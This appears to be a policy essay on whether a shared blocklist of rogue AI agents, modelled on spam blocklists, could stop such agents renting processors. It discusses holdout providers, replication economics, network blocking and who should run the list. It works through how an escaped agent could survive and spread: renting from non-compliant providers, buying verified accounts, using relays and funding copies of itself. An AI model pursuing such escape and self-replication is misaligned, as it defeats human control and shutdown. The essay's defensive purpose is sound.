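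The attacks of autumn 2026 suggest that faster warnings might prevent losses. Wiz traced two stolen keys that gave access to AI models. In both cases somebody made a single test query about 30 minutes after the theft, from a home internet address that was being used to try several organisations' keys at once. The same version of the same program had examined both keys. Mass use began on the fourth day in one case and after seven days in the other, and together the thieves ran up more than $100,000 in charges at list prices. If somebody had recognised the tests and warned the owners, they would have had days to replace their keys.

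Some warnings get a fuller response than others. Northflank, one of the platforms attacked, told its customers to replace all their credentials after Wiz alerted it. But when researchers at the identity company Okta reported a service called Poison Claude, Cloudflare put a phishing warning in front of the service's website and apparently declined to act against the address customers used to reach it.

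### What the last 5% is worth

Even if these obstacles disappeared and nearly every provider joined, a compute list would restrict an agent less than a blocklist restricts a spammer, because a spammer needs access to many receivers and an agent needs only one host. If receivers holding 95% of mailboxes honour a blocklist, a listed spammer who sends a million messages reaches at most about 50,000 people. His costs stay the same while his income falls by 95%, which would ruin most spammers. If providers holding 95% of rentable processors honour a compute list, a listed agent can still rent from the other 5%.

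An example with invented numbers shows what such a list would still achieve. Suppose there are 2 million rentable processors, a tenth of them are idle at any time, and each copy of an agent needs eight. Of the 200,000 idle processors, 10,000 belong to holdouts, the providers that ignore the list.

| Copies of the agent | Processors needed | If no provider uses a list | If only the holdouts accept it |
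|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | Fits | Fits |
| 1,000 | 8,000 | Fits | Fits, using 80% of the holdouts' idle processors |
| 10,000 | 80,000 | Fits | Only 1,250 copies fit |

The largest possible population falls from 25,000 copies to 1,250, the same 95% that the spammer loses. Keeping out even a single copy would take more than 99.996% compliance, because the holdouts would need to have fewer than eight idle processors between them. The list would therefore be much better at limiting an agent's spread than at preventing its survival. Whether that is worth the trouble depends on how much harm a few copies can do. An operation that needs thousands of copies would run short of processors, but a single agent could still steal credentials or wait for an opportunity.

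The ceiling of 1,250 isn't fixed either. Agents with money could outbid the holdouts' other customers or pay for new machines.

Higher prices could also slow an agent's growth. Suppose that one copy earns $5,000 a month and pays $2,000 to rent its processors. It can save the first month's rent for a second copy in about 20 days. If holdouts charge double, it saves only $1,000 a month and needs four months. At triple the price, it runs out of money.

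However, the underground market suggests that illicit supply can be cheap. Jet Night, a service that resells access to AI models, charges about $60 a month for what would legitimately cost $100 to $250. Google's investigators believe it can make a profit only by using stolen keys. Jet Night sells access to models rather than renting out processors, but thieves can undercut honest suppliers of either because somebody else pays the bill. But Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that the average advertised price of an AI-related account more than doubled during 2026.

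Agents could use the same market to get back into the other 95%. ITIF points out that criminals can buy verified cloud accounts from other people, and an agent that did so would present details that matched no entry on the list.

Another reply is that providers that didn't follow the list would be easier to watch, because investigators could concentrate on a few companies. This is plausible if those companies are in a country whose police can demand their records. Otherwise, a list could make surveillance harder. NSTAC notes that the FBI may prefer hackers to stay on American machines, where it can monitor them, and that evidence held by a foreign provider may be impossible to obtain.

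### Pressure on the holdouts

Blocklist operators put pressure on hosting companies by widening a listing. The equivalent for compute would be to list a holdout's whole network, so that other networks refuse its traffic. Official advice already exists for treating bulletproof hosts in a similar way. CISA's *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), which the American cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, suggests that internet providers do the following:

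1. Agree on a code of conduct, and make it binding in the contracts under which they exchange traffic.
2. Block all the malicious address ranges in a network for a set period, for example 90 days.
3. Ask the network's owner, or the company that connects it to the internet, to confirm that the abusive customers have gone.
4. If nobody has acted, block the ranges for another period, and repeat.

An agent on a blocked network could keep computing, but it would have trouble earning money, attacking anyone or copying itself elsewhere. But a relay on one unblocked machine would restore its connection, and few networks seem to enforce even Spamhaus' DROP list, so the 5% problem applies to networks as well as processors.

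A holdout can also change its identity. CISA warns that a bulletproof host can get a new network number within two to five business days and move its addresses there. A company with a building full of AI processors can't move the hardware that quickly, so investigators could track the company from one number to the next. But some bulletproof hosts resell machines that belong to legitimate companies, so they have no building of their own by which investigators could identify them.

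Blocking a holdout's whole network would mostly harm innocent customers. If the holdout had 2,000 customers, three of them rogue agents, a 90-day block would cut the other 1,997 off from much of the internet for everything they run there. This is worse than blocked email, because a sender whose mail bounces can telephone instead. Spamhaus reserves its list of entire networks for those that send no legitimate traffic, so a company whose only fault is failing to check new customers carefully would not qualify. Blocking individual address ranges, as CISA's advice allows, would do less damage, as long as the holdout doesn't keep moving the agents around.

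Chip suppliers could apply pressure without disconnecting anyone. Nvidia already requires partners to join its Fleet Intelligence tracking system to keep their official status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*. It could add a condition about rogue agents and refuse new chips to providers that ignored it. This would work slowly and wouldn't affect chips a provider already owned or bought elsewhere. Nvidia's influence may also be shrinking. JPMorgan puts Nvidia's share of future computing agreements with leading AI developers at 39%, compared with more than 80% from 2023 to 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*.

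### A non-profit, a consortium or a public body

Whoever ran the list would need evidence from providers without coming under their control. The table compares an outside non-profit like Spamhaus, a consortium of providers, and a government agency or international regulator as possible operators.

| | Outside non-profit | Industry consortium | Public body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Good, unless a few providers supply most of its money and data | Weak, because members may compete with the customers they list | Independent of providers, but exposed to political pressure |
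| Evidence | What providers and victims volunteer, plus its own decoys | Members' account and payment records | Can demand records within its jurisdiction |
| Accountability | Providers can leave, and listed parties can sue | Mainly to its members | To courts and legislators |
| Resilience | Small budget, vulnerable to lawsuits and attacks | Ample resources, but a large member can walk out | Secure funding, but a new government can change its purpose |

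The best argument for a non-profit is that it has no stake in who rents processors. It could list a large cloud's reseller as readily as a small firm's customer, and it could cover several countries without belonging to any of their governments. Spamhaus has shown that such an organisation can survive for decades. But Spamhaus has spamtraps and many receivers, and it depends little on any one receiver. A non-profit running a compute list would get most of its evidence, and probably most of its income, from a few large clouds, so it would hesitate to offend any of them.

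A consortium of cloud providers would start with better evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology recommends an industry-led association that begins with American cloud providers of all sizes and later admits reputable foreign ones. Its members could connect their fraud teams first and automate the exchange between them later. The institute would not make government agencies standing members, partly because customers might then mistake the consortium for a surveillance programme. Microsoft partly funded the institute's study and most of the working group came from cloud providers, so the study's preference for industry control is unsurprising, though its reasons may still be good.

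The case against a consortium is that its members would decide who may buy from their competitors. Some large cloud companies develop AI models themselves and rent processors to start-ups that do the same, so they could benefit from a doubtful entry against a start-up. The 2015 American statute on sharing threat information also protected companies against antitrust claims, according to the Atlantic Council, so its uncertain future is a particular problem for this design. The institute also leaves open who would be liable if a member followed a faulty recommendation, and how to stop an infiltrator from corrupting the shared detection model. The members also do not always get along. NetChoice, a trade group that represents Amazon and Google, used its objections to the identity-check rule to attack Microsoft's security record, The Record reported.

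Only a public body could oblige unwilling providers to take part. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes that the American government require providers of advanced AI computing to report high-risk customers and refuse service to customers the government names. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would have national or international regulators inspect providers' identity records and usage logs. A public body could also give wrongly listed customers a hearing and a right to go to court, and shield providers that act in good faith.

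A government could enforce such a list only within its borders, and the providers that refuse to follow it might be elsewhere. Governments also tend to collect more information than they return. Briefers told NSTAC that banks report suspicious transactions to the government and hear nothing back. A compute list run this way wouldn't warn the next provider about an abusive customer. Experts cited by The Record think identity checks could cost the cloud industry billions of dollars, and NSTAC doubted that the checks would reduce abuse. A senior official in the Biden administration objected to NSTAC's report, saying that responsible companies in most industries know who their customers are.

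Recent American proposals mostly address a different problem. The AI Kill Switch Act would require leading AI developers to keep the ability to shut down their models, according to *AI models are escaping their cages*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. A developer's switch wouldn't stop a copy of a model that an agent was running on rented processors, since somebody would first have to find the machine.

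No single design does well on everything, but they could be combined. Providers could supply the evidence, a non-profit with its own reviewers could decide on entries and appeals, and a law could require large providers to check the list and protect them when they follow it carefully. Nobody seems to have proposed this combination for rogue agents. The providers that report an account would not have the final say over it, but decisions would be slower.

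### Blocklist practices worth copying

Spamhaus' pricing would suit a compute list. Large clouds could pay for access while small ones used the list for free, which would remove one excuse for not following it. As with Spamhaus, listed customers should never pay for removal. Providers should also keep local copies of the list, so that an attack on the operator's servers wouldn't leave them without it.

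Users' freedom to leave would restrain the operator of a compute list differently than it restrains Spamhaus. Thousands of mail receivers use Spamhaus, so one leaving has little effect. If a single large cloud left a compute list, the list could lose a sizeable share of its evidence and coverage. The cloud could therefore punish the operator, or threaten to, for listing the cloud's own resellers or business partners. Having clouds commit to a fixed contribution over several years would weaken that threat.

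A compute list must also fail safely. When some abandoned blocklists began returning "listed" for every query, receivers refused legitimate mail for hours or longer. If providers used a list to freeze accounts, the same fault could cut off every customer, including hospitals and shops. Each entry should therefore carry the operator's digital signature and an expiry date, and a provider should treat a missing or unsigned answer as no entry. Rogue agents could get through during an outage, but innocent customers wouldn't be shut down.
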